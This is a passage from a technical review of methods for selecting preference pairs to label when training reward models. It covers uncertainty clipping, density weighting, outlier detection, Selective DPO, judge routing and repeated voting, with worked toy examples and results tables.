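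Simulated votes can't settle the question of outliers, because they come from a reward model, and another reward model can in principle learn to predict them. That part of the experiment needs human labels, with several votes per pair to distinguish near ties from pairs that people agree on but the model keeps getting wrong. MultiPref would be a suitable dataset to start with, because several annotators judged every pair.

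## Clipping the most uncertain items

If harmful pairs collect at the top of the ranking, a program can skip the top and take its batch from a little further down. Researchers call this clipping. It needs no labels or extra model, unlike the dataset maps of Karamcheti and colleagues, but it also skips any informative pairs that score very highly. Whether it helps depends on how many harmful pairs there are and where they rank.

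### Three ways to set the cutoff

Gonsior, Magino and colleagues (2022), in *To Softmax, or Not to Softmax*, proposed clipping as a remedy for outliers in text classification. Their preprint had one version, which ignores a fixed share of the pool. The later journal article, *Comparing and Improving Active Learning Uncertainty Measures for Transformer Models* (2024), added two versions that look for a cutoff in the scores themselves. In each round of the labelling loop, the program does the following:

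1. It gives every unlabelled item an uncertainty score.
2. It sets a cutoff by one of three rules.
   - Top-k clipping puts the cutoff at a fixed percentile. At the 95th percentile, it excludes the most uncertain 5%.
   - First peak clipping fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, starts at the highest score and moves down until the curve reaches its first peak.
   - First valley clipping goes past that peak and stops at the low point behind it.
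3. It ignores every item above the cutoff.
4. It sends the highest-scoring of the remaining items to the labellers.

The first-peak rule also caps the number of items it removes at the number top-k clipping would remove, because some distributions have no separate peak on the right.

The two newer rules rely on a pattern that Gonsior and colleagues saw in one round of selection on TREC-6, a dataset of questions sorted into six types. The distributions of two of their uncertainty scores had a large hump of ordinary values and a small hump at the highest values. They theorised that the small hump consisted of outliers. If so, a cutoff between the humps removes nearly all the outliers, while a cutoff at the small hump's peak leaves about half of them at the top of the ranking.

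### The toy pool after clipping

The toy pool of 10,000 pairs described earlier had 300 outliers, and 74 of them entered the first batch of 100. The table shows what happens when the program first drops the top of the ranking. The last column is for a pool of the same size with 800 outliers.

| Share clipped | Outliers in the next 100 | Ordinary pairs dropped | Outliers in the next 100, pool with 800 outliers |
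|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 | 88 |
| 2% | 57 | 56 | 88 |
| 5% | 15 | 232 | 78 |
| 10% | 1 | 702 | 25 |

Clipping 5% works well in the original pool. The 500 dropped pairs include 268 of the 300 outliers, and the batch now has 85 ordinary pairs instead of 26. For the batch to match a random one, each of these need only be as useful as 1.14 average labels, compared with 3.7 without clipping. However, clipping also removes 232 ordinary pairs, which are the most uncertain ordinary pairs in the pool and perhaps the most useful.

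With 800 outliers, the same cutoff removes 435, but several hundred remain and make up most of the next batch. To work, clipping therefore has to remove roughly as many items as there are outliers near the top, and a team that hasn't labelled the pool doesn't know that number.

The adaptive rules, which are meant to solve this problem, wouldn't help here. In the original pool, the outliers only make the right-hand slope of the main hump less steep and don't form a separate peak. The first peak from the right is therefore the main one, at a score of about 0.5, and the 5% limit sets the cutoff instead. With 800 outliers there is a separate peak, at about 0.785, but cutting there would remove about 575 pairs, so the limit applies again. A cutoff in the valley between the peaks, without any limit, would remove about 940 pairs and leave 32 outliers in the next batch instead of 78. A few isolated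 items at the far right can also produce a tiny peak in the smooth curve, and a cutoff there removes almost nothing.

### The test on text classification

Gonsior and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on seven datasets. One contains news stories labelled by topic, and another contains questions labelled by type. The other five have only two classes each. Three of these cover whether a review is positive, one whether a sentence is grammatical, and one whether a sentence is subjective. Every run started with 25 labelled texts and added 25 in each of 20 rounds, reaching 525. They repeated each run ten times with different starting texts and compared average accuracy over the last five rounds, because accuracy fluctuated too much in the early ones.

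Gonsior and colleagues also tested whether better uncertainty estimates would help. Neural networks usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two labels is the logistic formula used for preference pairs. Softmax probabilities are often overconfident, so they tried eight alternatives. Some adjust the softmax, such as temperature scaling, which divides the outputs by a constant to make the probabilities less extreme. One averages 50 predictions made with dropout. TrustScore doesn't use the network's probabilities and instead compares a text's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. Two measure disagreement in an ensemble of five models. They used a separate copy of the classifier to select texts, so that an alternative score could affect accuracy only through the texts it picked.

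For BERT, no score beat random selection without clipping, but most did with it. For RoBERTa, many scores already beat random selection, and clipping improved them further. To compare the three clipping rules, the researchers averaged the percentage change in accuracy across datasets, starting sets and scores. Every rule improved almost every score. First peak clipping had the highest average gain, slightly ahead of dropping the top 5%. The results of all three rules were almost identical, as we would expect if the 5% limit often determined the cutoff.

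The researchers' central finding, which they call paradoxical, is that uncertainty sampling works better with a slightly imperfect uncertainty score, because a perfect one would pick mostly outliers. Plain softmax did about as well as most of the alternatives. The best alternative was evidential neural networks in the preprint but dropout in the 2024 version of the article, so the small differences between the better scores probably don't mean much.

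The ensembles did far worse than everything else. One of them used vote entropy, which is based on how many of the five models vote for each class, and it was the only score that clipping did not improve. This may be because five models voting on two classes can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives the score just three possible values. If more than 5% of the texts split the models 3–2, they all tie for the highest score, and dropping the top 5% removes only some of them. The vote-counting score that *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* used for clips of behaviour could have the same problem.

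### How far the result can be trusted

Gonsior and colleagues chose the 5% threshold by trying several values, and report that thresholds of up to 10% also worked. They don't describe a separate group of datasets for this tuning, so the reported gains may be somewhat larger than a new user would get. A team with an unlabelled pool can't tune the threshold without paying for labels. The researchers warn that clipping is unnecessary, and could do harm, when a dataset is small or its labels are clean.

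Clipping isn't always needed for BERT either. Schröder and colleagues used the same schedule, and selecting by any of their uncertainty scores without clipping gave higher final accuracy than random selection. The two projects used different collections of datasets, and the later one averaged the last five rounds instead of reporting the final one. Even so, the difference in results means that the failure clipping repaired doesn't happen with BERT in general.

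Clipping a fixed percentage also skips many more texts in a large pool than in a small one. The news dataset has 120,000 training texts, so clipping 5% skips 6,000 of them, about 11 times as many as the experiment labels in total. The first batch, which would otherwise come from the top 0.02% of the ranking, then starts at rank 6,001. In the question dataset, which has 5,452 texts, it starts at about rank 274.

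#### Whether the clipped texts were outliers

Gonsior and colleagues offer only indirect evidence that the clipped texts were outliers, because nobody read the texts to check. They measured how much the selections made with different scores overlapped, and found that the overlap usually fell slightly after clipping. They infer that all the scores had been selecting the same outliers. But the overlap could have fallen for another reason. Few texts have extreme scores, so different methods are likely to agree on them. Further down the ranking, thousands of texts have nearly the same score, and a slight change in the scores is enough to replace all 25 selected texts.

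In a more informative comparison, the researchers trained a model on all the labels and noted which texts it still got wrong, since these were likely to be outliers. If clipping works by removing outliers, it should reduce the number of these texts selected. It did so with RoBERTa, but the number rose slightly with BERT, even though BERT was the model that needed clipping to beat random selection. The test isn't decisive, because a model trained on every label can memorise some of its outliers, but it doesn't support the outlier explanation for BERT.

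Clipping raised accuracy most on the news and question datasets, the only two with more than two classes, which suggests another explanation for the gains. With several classes, least confidence favours texts for which the model spreads probability across many classes, whereas margin favours those for which it splits probability mainly between two. Clipping the top of a least-confidence ranking mostly removes texts of the first kind.

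Two of the paper's results fit this account. On the news dataset, margin without clipping picked about the same mix of classes as the other scores did with clipping. Margin was also one of the few scores that clipping didn't improve on these two datasets. Some of the benefit of clipping may therefore come from correcting a bias that least confidence has when there are many classes. A preference pair has only two labels, so margin and least confidence rank pairs identically, and clipping has no such bias to correct.

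#### A puzzle about entropy

The preprint reports that clipping badly hurt entropy, and suggests that calculating the entropy already cancels the effect of outliers. This explanation can't be right for most of the datasets, because they have two classes. With two classes, entropy and least confidence rank the texts identically, so clipping 5% removes the same texts from both. Apart from chance differences in training, entropy could do worse than least confidence only on the news and question datasets, where clipping helped the other scores most. Any other difference must come from how the program applied the cutoff to entropy.

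The 2024 article is unclear about whether clipping helps entropy. Its main results section reports that clipping generally benefits every score except vote entropy, which would include entropy, but a later passage on the overlap between selections still mentions a strong negative effect on entropy. This matters little in practice for preference pairs, because if clipping helps least confidence on two-label data, it must help entropy equally.

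### Capping instead of removing

A gentler approach than excluding items is to limit how much a high uncertainty score can raise an item's chance of being labeled. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) adopted this approach in *Optimal Sample Selection Through Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Deep Learning* after a method with a mathematical guarantee failed in practice.

Their method, COPS, draws items at random, with some more likely than others. For a simple two-class model, they proved that the best selection weight for an unlabelled item x is proportional to

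√(p(1 − p)) × s(x)

Here p is the predicted probability of one class, and s(x) measures the uncertainty in the model's score for x that comes from having few similar items in the data. The first factor is largest at p = 0.5. One can estimate the second by training several models and measuring how much their scores for x vary. Training then divides each item's influence by its selection weight, so that items drawn more often don't count for more overall.

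The proof assumes that the model can represent the true pattern in the data. When Lin and colleagues applied COPS to neural networks, it sometimes did worse than drawing images uniformly at random. The clearest case was a test of telling planes from cars, with 600 training images selected from 8,000, in which COPS reached 75.26% accuracy and uniform sampling reached 88.31%. COPS used the images' labels to select them in this test, but it also lost to uniform sampling in some tests where it selected without labels. The selected images were far more uncertain than the pool as a whole.

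Lin and colleagues capped the selection weight u at a fixed value α, but still divided each item's influence in training by the original u. For example, a pool might contain 97 ordinary items with a weight of 1 and three outliers with a weight of 20.

| Rule | Outliers among the items drawn | Outliers' share of the influence in training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 3% | 3% |
| Uncapped weights | 38% | 3% |
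| Weights capped at 3 | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% clipped, then uniform sampling | 0% | 0% |

Without a cap, 38% of the labels go to outliers, and each of these has a twentieth of an ordinary label's influence, so most of the money spent on them is wasted. The cap reduces this waste. It also pushes the outliers' influence below their share of the pool, which protects the model if their labels are misleading. Unlike clipping, the cap leaves every outlier some chance of selection.

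Lin and colleagues tested the explanation with a simulation of 201,000 items, 1,000 of which belonged to a rare type. They corrupted the rare type's labels to varying degrees. The share of positive labels stayed at its true value of 88% in the mildest version and fell to 27% in the most severe. Uncapped COPS did well when the labels were correct, but its performance fell as the corruption increased, eventually below that of uniform sampling. With severe corruption, the capped version did better than both.

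With correct labels, a uniform draw of 1,000 items would include about five of the rare type, and a draw using the formula's optimal weights would include about 29. However, Lin and colleagues' printed algorithm for the simulation appears to leave out the square root that the proof requires, and without it the draw would include about 154. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, some of the harm that the cap corrected may have come from weights that were more extreme than the theory recommends.

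The simulation's design also favours limiting labels on the rare items, because those items have wrong labels in training and correct ones in the test. If labellers had judged them correctly and the model had merely been uncertain about them, the limit would have withheld useful information.

Capped COPS beat uniform sampling and several other selection rules on three image datasets, with the largest gains on the one that contained real mistakes by human annotators. On that dataset, uncapped COPS picked a higher proportion of mislabelled images than uniform sampling did, but the capped version did not. This is more direct evidence than Gonsior and colleagues provide, because the true labels were available to check against. Capped COPS also beat uniform sampling on film reviews.

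But COPS needs many labels before it can start. In the plane and car test, Lin and colleagues estimated uncertainty with ten networks trained on 2,000 other labelled images, more than three times the number they then selected. For the film reviews, they used 5,000 labelled texts to select another 2,000 to 10,000.

Capping the scores also helps little when the loop takes the top-ranked pairs, because it makes all the highest scores equal and the program has to choose among them at random. In the toy pool, a cap at the 95th percentile would give a batch of 100 with about 54 outliers, compared with 15 after clipping at the same point. Drawing from the whole pool in proportion to the capped scores would reduce the number of outliers to about four. But the ordinary pairs in that batch would have an average score of 0.53, barely above the 0.50 of a random batch, so most of the preference for uncertain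 pairs would be lost too.

### Selecting from the middle of the ranking

*Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning* (Ayllon, Castellanos and Ríos-Vila, 2026) compared five positions in the ranking to test how far down a program should go when clipping. Its models read scanned sheet music and write out the symbols. The researchers first trained them on computer-generated scores and then fine-tuned them on a few real ones. They used five collections of single staves, mostly from the 16th to 18th centuries, and two collections of full pages of piano music.

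The uncertainty score was one minus the average probability the model gave to the symbols it wrote. For each collection, the program selected 10, 25 or 50 images, and also 100 for the staves, by one of these rules:

- the highest uncertainty
- closest to the third quartile, the point that a quarter of the images exceed
- closest to the mean
- closest to the first quartile, the point that three quarters exceed
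- the lowest uncertainty

Selecting either the most or the least uncertain images worked about as well as random selection, or worse. On the staves, images with uncertainty near the mean or the third quartile gave the fewest errors. On full pages, images near the first quartile worked best in the detailed results, although the third quartile is given for both in the article's conclusion. Ayllon and colleagues think full pages need a different rule because their page model needs more data and benefits from a stable training set.

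They believe that outliers spoiled both ends of the ranking. They did not inspect or remove any, but one of their comparisons supports this belief. Because they had the correct transcriptions, they could also select the images on which the model made the most errors. With ten images, this left an error rate 8.7 percentage points higher than selecting the images with the lowest confidence. The gap was 10.5 points with 50 images and 1.6 with 100. This result agrees with the claim of Gonsior and colleagues that a perfect score would make things worse, and it doesn't depend on guessing what a hump in a histogram contains.

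The experiments had only one round of selection, and the researchers fine-tuned once for each active rule but averaged the random results over ten repeats. Small differences between neighbouring positions may therefore be due to chance. The third quartile is also a much more drastic cutoff than 5%. In the toy pool, it is a score of about 0.59, which is below almost every outlier but not far above the pool's average of 0.51.

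### What clipping would remove from preference pairs

Nobody appears to have published a test of clipping on preference pairs. The existing evidence comes from classification and transcription, where a correct answer usually exists. The effect of clipping on a pool of comparisons would depend mainly on the acquisition score.

Entropy, margin and least confidence all rank the pairs with predictions closest to 50% first. Near ties are common among these pairs, so clipping does remove some, but the next pairs in the ranking are almost the same. Gleave and Irving's reward model for summaries was right about 62% of the time and well calibrated. If its reward gaps followed a normal distribution centred on zero, with a spread that matches this accuracy, the most uncertain 5% of pairs would have predictions between 49% and 51%. After clipping, the program would label pairs at 51%, which are just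 as likely to be near ties. It would have to drop about a quarter of the pool to reach pairs at 55%. Even for a model that is right 80% of the time, clipping 5% would remove only predictions between about 46% and 54%.

The adaptive rules would be of little use in such a pool because they depend on there being a small hump to the right of the main one. Here the pairs are most densely packed at the top of the scale, so the first peak from the right would contain the bulk of the pool.

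How well clipping works also depends on the number of near ties. In the sample that Padmakumar and colleagues studied, 26 of the 150 pairs (17%) were paraphrases. A real pool with a similar share would resemble the toy pool with 800 outliers, where clipping 5% changed little. The problem could also get worse each round, as ordinary pairs move down the ranking and near ties stay at the top.

Clipping is more likely to work with ensemble variance or BALD, because both rank near ties low and garbled or off-topic text near the top. In the earlier example with four pairs, clipping the pair with the highest variance would remove D, the garbled one, and keep B, whose label would help decide between the ensemble members. A, B and D have the same entropy, so clipping by entropy might remove any of them.

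Clipping by variance might remove rare but informative pairs, such as the one with a short correct answer and a long wrong one, along with the bad ones. It also can't remove pairs that depend on missing facts if every member predicts a probability near 50%, because the variance is then low.

The effect of a 5% cutoff also depends on how the program draws its candidates. Muldrew and colleagues scored 2,048 pairs per round and labelled 128, so an uncertainty-based rule with this cutoff would skip the top 102 pairs and label the next 128. Gleave and Irving's program took the highest-scoring of 16 random pairs. Since 5% of 16 is less than one pair, the nearest equivalent is to label the second-highest pair instead. In the toy pool, this would reduce the number of outliers among 100 labelled pairs from 34 to about 11.

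That change would be an easy first test, since the Reddit comparisons already have labels and the new rule only picks the pair one place lower in the ranking. The test would need several times as many training runs as Gleave and Irving's five per rule, and a third group of runs trained on a random pair from each 16. If the second-highest pair beat the highest but only matched the random one, clipping would have undone the harm from choosing the most uncertain pair but would not have reduced the number of labels needed.

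## Filtering by typicality and learnability, and what a filter can lose

Clipping removes every pair above an uncertainty cutoff, whether it is garbled or merely unusual. A filter tries to tell garbled pairs from unusual ones using information other than the uncertainty ranking. Some filters need only the text of the outputs, so a program can apply them before anyone labels a pair. Others also need the labels, so they can clean up a labeled dataset but can't reduce the amount of labeling.

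### Density weighting

Density weighting multiplies a pair's uncertainty by its average similarity to the pool:

Score(x) = u(x) × [(1/N) Σ sim(x, x_j)]^β

Here u(x) is the uncertainty of pair x, N is the number of pairs in the pool, and sim(x, x_j) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the features of pairs x and x_j. The exponent β controls how much typicality counts. At β = 0, the ranking depends on uncertainty alone.

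The table gives four invented pairs, with entropy as the uncertainty score and β = 1.

| Pair | Uncertainty | Average similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary pair | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Rare pair, with a short correct answer and a long wrong one | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Garbled text | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The garbled pair drops to the bottom, as intended. But the near tie stays at the top. Its text is as typical as the ordinary pair's, so no value of β would change their order. The rare pair falls almost as far as the garbled one, although its label could correct a preference for long answers.

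A small difference in similarity can remove outliers. In the toy pool of 10,000 pairs, suppose all ordinary pairs are equally typical and the outliers are 10% less similar to the pool. Density weighting would then reduce the outliers in the first batch of 100 from 74 to about 20. If the outliers were 20% less similar, almost none would remain.

The method works less well when outliers resemble one another. Suppose the similarity is 0.5 between two ordinary pairs, 0.9 between two outliers, and 0.1 between an ordinary pair and an outlier. If outliers make up 3% of the pool, their average similarity to the pool is 0.12, compared with 0.49 for ordinary pairs. If they make up 25%, the averages are 0.30 and 0.40. The collective outliers that Karamcheti and colleagues found in visual question answering would be even harder to detect, because each one looked ordinary on its own.

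For preference pairs, the choice of features also matters. If the program compares only prompts, a garbled answer to a common question looks typical. If it uses the difference between the two outputs' features, swapping the outputs reverses the sign of the similarity, so the program has to ignore the sign.

### Outlier detectors

Density weighting lowers the rank of unusual items, whereas an outlier detector can exclude them. Mandivarapu, Camp and Estrada (2020), in *Deep Active Learning via Open-Set Recognition*, used one to select images for labelling. Their network compresses each image into 60 numbers, called its latent vector, and predicts the class from these. The detector works in three steps:

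1. It averages the latent vectors of the correctly classified images in each class.
2. It measures the distance of each of these images from its class average, and fits a Weibull distribution (a curve often used for extreme values) to the distances.
3. It uses the fitted curves to judge whether a new image is too far from every class to belong to any of them.

The researchers tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs of animals and vehicles. They added 10,000 images of house numbers, Japanese characters or clothing from another dataset to the pool. If the program selected one of these, the labeller rejected it, but the selection still used up part of the labelling budget. Selection with the detector clearly beat random selection and was only slightly less accurate than selection from a clean pool.

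Part of this advantage comes from avoiding foreign images, which would make up at least a sixth of a random selection. Mandivarapu and colleagues compared the detector only with random selection on the mixed pools, so we don't know how well uncertainty sampling would have done without the detector. The foreign images were also easy to recognise. A detector might find a cookie notice among summaries just as easily, but it would probably miss the pair about attendance at a council meeting, because the text is ordinary and only the facts are missing.

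A reward model has no classes, so a detector for preference pairs would need something else to compare each pair with. The labelled pairs would be a poor choice, because disagreement scores are designed to find pairs unlike them, and the detector would exclude those pairs. A better detector would compare each pair with the whole pool, or with the kind of text the reward model will have to judge.

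### Removing pairs the model can't learn

Typicality doesn't show whether a model can learn a pair's label. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured learnability directly for models trained with DPO by recording the training step after which a model reliably favoured the preferred output in each of 300 test pairs. Four models, each trained on ten different subsets of the data, learned the pairs in much the same order.

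Checking every pair after every training step is expensive, so the researchers used validation loss instead. This is −log P, where P is the probability that a model gives to the recorded label of a pair it was not trained on. The two measures ranked pairs almost identically, with correlations of about 0.93. Their method, Selective DPO, uses validation loss as follows:

1. Split the labelled pairs into two random halves and train a model on each.
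2. Calculate each model's loss on the other half.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Discard the pairs with the highest average loss, and train the final model on the rest, from easiest to hardest.

With natural logarithms, a wrong prediction has a loss above 0.69 and a correct one below it. If the models predict 70% of the labels correctly, discarding the half of the pairs with the highest loss removes roughly the 30% they get wrong and the 20% they get right with the least confidence. An uncertainty ranking can't identify the same pairs, because confident wrong predictions can't be distinguished from confident correct ones before the pairs are labeled.

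Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of the roughly 61,000 pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to a GPT-4 model's.

| Model | Test | Ordinary DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 17.0% |
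| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 24.1% |

The improvement came mainly from leaving out difficult pairs, since shuffling the easy ones gave similar results to sorting them. Labelling errors don't seem to be the main problem, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, Argilla, did not prevent the drop in performance. The researchers conclude that these pairs exceed the model's capacity. In support, they found that the best share of Argilla to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A pair that is an outlier for one model can therefore be useful for training another.

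The size of the gain is less certain. Gao and colleagues took the results for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper and chose the 50% cutoff using the AlpacaEval prompts. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Selective DPO with a different judge. With Llama-3-8B, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. With an instruction-tuned version of Llama, the adjusted rate fell from 19.5% to 3.3%. Pang and colleagues were testing a competing method, but their results suggest that some of the original gain came from Selective DPO's tendency to produce longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

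Selective DPO doesn't reduce labelling costs, because it needs labels to compute the losses for every pair, including those it discards. It can only prevent harmful training, and this takes extra computation. Training six models on half the data each takes as much computation as three passes through the full dataset, and training the final model adds another half pass.

To save labels, a filter would have to predict which pairs are difficult before anyone labels them. Gao and colleagues looked at simpler measures, such as answer length and the difference in scores from another reward model or GPT-4, but the values for easy and difficult pairs overlapped too much to tell them apart. A team could instead label one batch, find the difficult pairs in it and avoid similar pairs later, much as Lan and colleagues did with flaws in computer code.

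It is also unclear whether the result applies to separate reward models. Gao and colleagues tested only DPO, which changes the probabilities of the answers. When two answers are very similar, DPO can make both less likely, including the preferred one. A separate reward model only scores answers, so it doesn't have this problem.

### What a filter can lose

Filters also remove difficult pairs that a reward model may need. If the model scores arithmetic badly, for example, pairs about arithmetic will be difficult for it, but training on them could correct it. Filtering before labelling makes the loss harder to notice, because nobody finds out what the labels would have been.

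Gao and colleagues give examples from Argilla that illustrate the risk. Some of the hardest pairs were probably mislabeled. In one, a rambling answer full of exclamations was marked as better than a plain "Yes." At about the 60% mark in the ranking, where performance began to fall, the labels were correct but the tasks were demanding, such as adding two large numbers or translating from Japanese to Filipino. A cutoff near this point would remove both kinds of pairs.

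The researchers also tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9% | 44.4% | 43.7% |

All four models did worse with the filter than with ordinary DPO, slightly for Gemma but by a large margin for Mistral. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score back to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing mathematical examples, but also note that Mistral often gave the right answer in the wrong format, so the drop overstates the loss of mathematical ability.

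Such a loss could easily go unnoticed in overall accuracy. If 2% of test pairs concern arithmetic and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points. The harm can also grow if such answers become more common as the language model changes.

Inspecting a random sample of the discarded pairs would reveal the larger losses. If 5% of the discarded pairs were valuable, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

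Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite of Gao and colleagues' filter. They keep the 10% of labelled pairs with the smallest gap, defined as the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the other's, which can be negative. A smaller gap means a higher loss, so this rule favours the kind of pair that Selective DPO discards. Qi and colleagues report that the selected 10% beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, across tests of both reward models and DPO. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Qi and colleagues measured the gaps with a different model from the one they trained. But the results show that difficulty alone isn't a reliable reason to discard a pair.

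Another option is to use difficult pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the preferred answer and ignores the other one. Pang and colleagues measured difficulty by the gap between the quality ratings AI models had given the two answers. They trained on most pairs with DPO, then used the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps for supervised fine-tuning. With Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval rate rose from 9.4% to 14.4%, but the Arena-Hard rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Even if the method works, it gives little reason to pay for labels on near ties, because when two answers are about equally good, either could probably serve as the example to copy. Supervised fine-tuning also can't replace comparisons for a reward model, which has to score answers rather than write them.

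### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Instead of discarding uncertain pairs, a program can ask a better judge about them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a fast model, which compares two answers, with DeepSeek-R1, a slower language model that reasons before giving a verdict. They trained the fast model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs and gave each new pair an uncertainty score:

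u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

Here φ stands for the features of the pair, λ is a constant, and Σ is a covariance matrix like the one in the last-layer Bayesian method, so the score measures epistemic uncertainty. Xu and colleagues chose this score because a stronger judge can do little to settle a true near tie.

Pairs that scored above a threshold went to DeepSeek-R1. The table compares this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs, on two sets of comparisons with known answers.

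| Test | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

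On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs produced 38% of the gain from sending all of them. Uncertain pairs took the judge longer, but choosing by uncertainty still did better after accounting for time. Sending 9.2% by uncertainty took 245 seconds and scored 89.2%, while sending 24.1% at random took 361 seconds and scored 88.2%.

The researchers then used the combined system to train a language model. With about 18% of comparisons going to the judge, the model's Arena-Hard win rate was 29.8%, slightly higher than with random routing (28.5%) or without the judge (28.1%).

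This success doesn't show that uncertainty sampling would improve a reward model, because Xu and colleagues didn't train the fast model on the judge's verdicts. A training label has to improve predictions on other pairs, so an isolated outlier can be a poor training example and still be worth sending to a judge, whose verdict only has to be right about that pair. The test sets also consist of pairs with a known better answer, so they contain few near ties, on which calls to the judge would be wasted. And a stronger judge can't settle a comparison that depends on missing facts unless it has access to them.

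### Relabelling uncertain and influential answers

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, did retrain the reward model. Their method, UGDA, reuses the answers that a language model writes while it is learning from an ensemble of reward models. It selects and labels them in four steps:

1. Rank the answers by the variance of the ensemble's rewards and keep the most uncertain half.
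2. Estimate the influence of each remaining answer on the language model, and keep the most influential half. This leaves a quarter of the original answers.
3. Ask GPT-4 or a person to score each answer from 1 to 5.
4. Convert the scores to the scale of each reward model and train it to predict them.

The influence estimate compares the direction in which training on an answer would move the model's weights with the direction in which training on a separate set of good answers would move them. If the directions are similar, training on the answer should also improve the model on that set. If they are unrelated, the influence is close to zero, so a filter that removes low-influence answers might eliminate garbled ones that have high variance but are irrelevant to other answers.

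Sun and colleagues added this step because they had observed that not all highly uncertain answers were valuable. They compared UGDA with retraining on a random quarter of the answers, also scored by GPT-4. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on helpfulness was 69.3% for UGDA and 66.4% for random selection, and accuracy on harmlessness was 68.5% and 66.1%. Selecting by uncertainty or influence alone did worse than using both.

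Labelling uncertain answers therefore helped when they were also influential, but UGDA may have had an advantage because the good answers used to estimate influence came from the same helpfulness and harmlessness test sets used to evaluate it. With a larger reward model, the resulting language model averaged 0.80 for harmlessness, compared with 0.61 after random selection, but the scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 when the researchers varied the two cutoffs. GPT-4 scored single answers, so the experiment didn't test whether comparisons between uncertain pairs would be equally useful.

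UGDA can lose rare cases as well. On RewardBench, it beat the other methods in every area except reasoning, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the selected answers included too few reasoning tasks. An influence filter keeps examples that help with its reference set, so it may discard useful examples of a kind that the set lacks.

### Asking several people

If uncertain pairs tend to have noisy labels, a team can collect more than one vote on each. The table assumes that labellers vote independently.

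| Share who would choose A | One vote favours A | Majority of three favours A | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 86% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 52% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 26% |

Extra votes are most useful for pairs on which people usually but not always agree. At 80% agreement, taking the majority of three votes instead of one roughly halves the chance of recording the minority view. For a near tie, extra votes barely make the majority label more reliable, but a split vote suggests that the pair may be close. Training can then use the share of votes instead of a single winner.

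A team can collect fewer votes by asking two people first and a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same majority as asking three, and takes an average of 2.1 votes at 95% agreement and 2.5 at 55%. A filter based on these votes would at least keep or drop a rare pair because of how people answered it, rather than how unusual it looked.

Each extra vote still spends money that could buy a label on a new pair. When a pool contains many similar pairs, single votes on several of them also average out the noise and cover more text. Repeated votes therefore make most sense for rare pairs with few neighbours. HelpSteer3-Preference used repeated judgements to control quality, not to test a selection rule. It remains untested whether repeated votes make the most uncertain pairs worth labelling. A fair experiment would compare, for example, 1,000 uncertain pairs with three votes each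 against 3,000 random pairs with one vote each.

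## Selection by size of the preference gap, information and diversity

Clipping, filtering and repeated votes all keep the uncertainty ranking and are meant to limit the damage it does. Other methods replace it entirely. Several recent rules rank pairs by the gap in quality between the two outputs, but some favor small gaps, some moderate ones and some large ones. Other rules select pairs to cover as many kinds as possible.

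### How much one comparison can reveal

Fisher information is a standard statistical measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. For a comparison, it follows from the Bradley-Terry formula in a few steps. As in the last-layer Bayesian method, suppose the reward is a sum of features with weights w, and let d be the features of output A minus those of output B, so that the reward gap is w·d. Let y be 1 if the labeller chooses A and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is:

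y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)

Its rate of change with the weights is (y − P)d, which is the push on the score gap multiplied by the feature difference. At the true weights, these pushes average zero because votes for A and votes for B balance out. The Fisher information is their variance:

I = P(1 − P) d dᵀ

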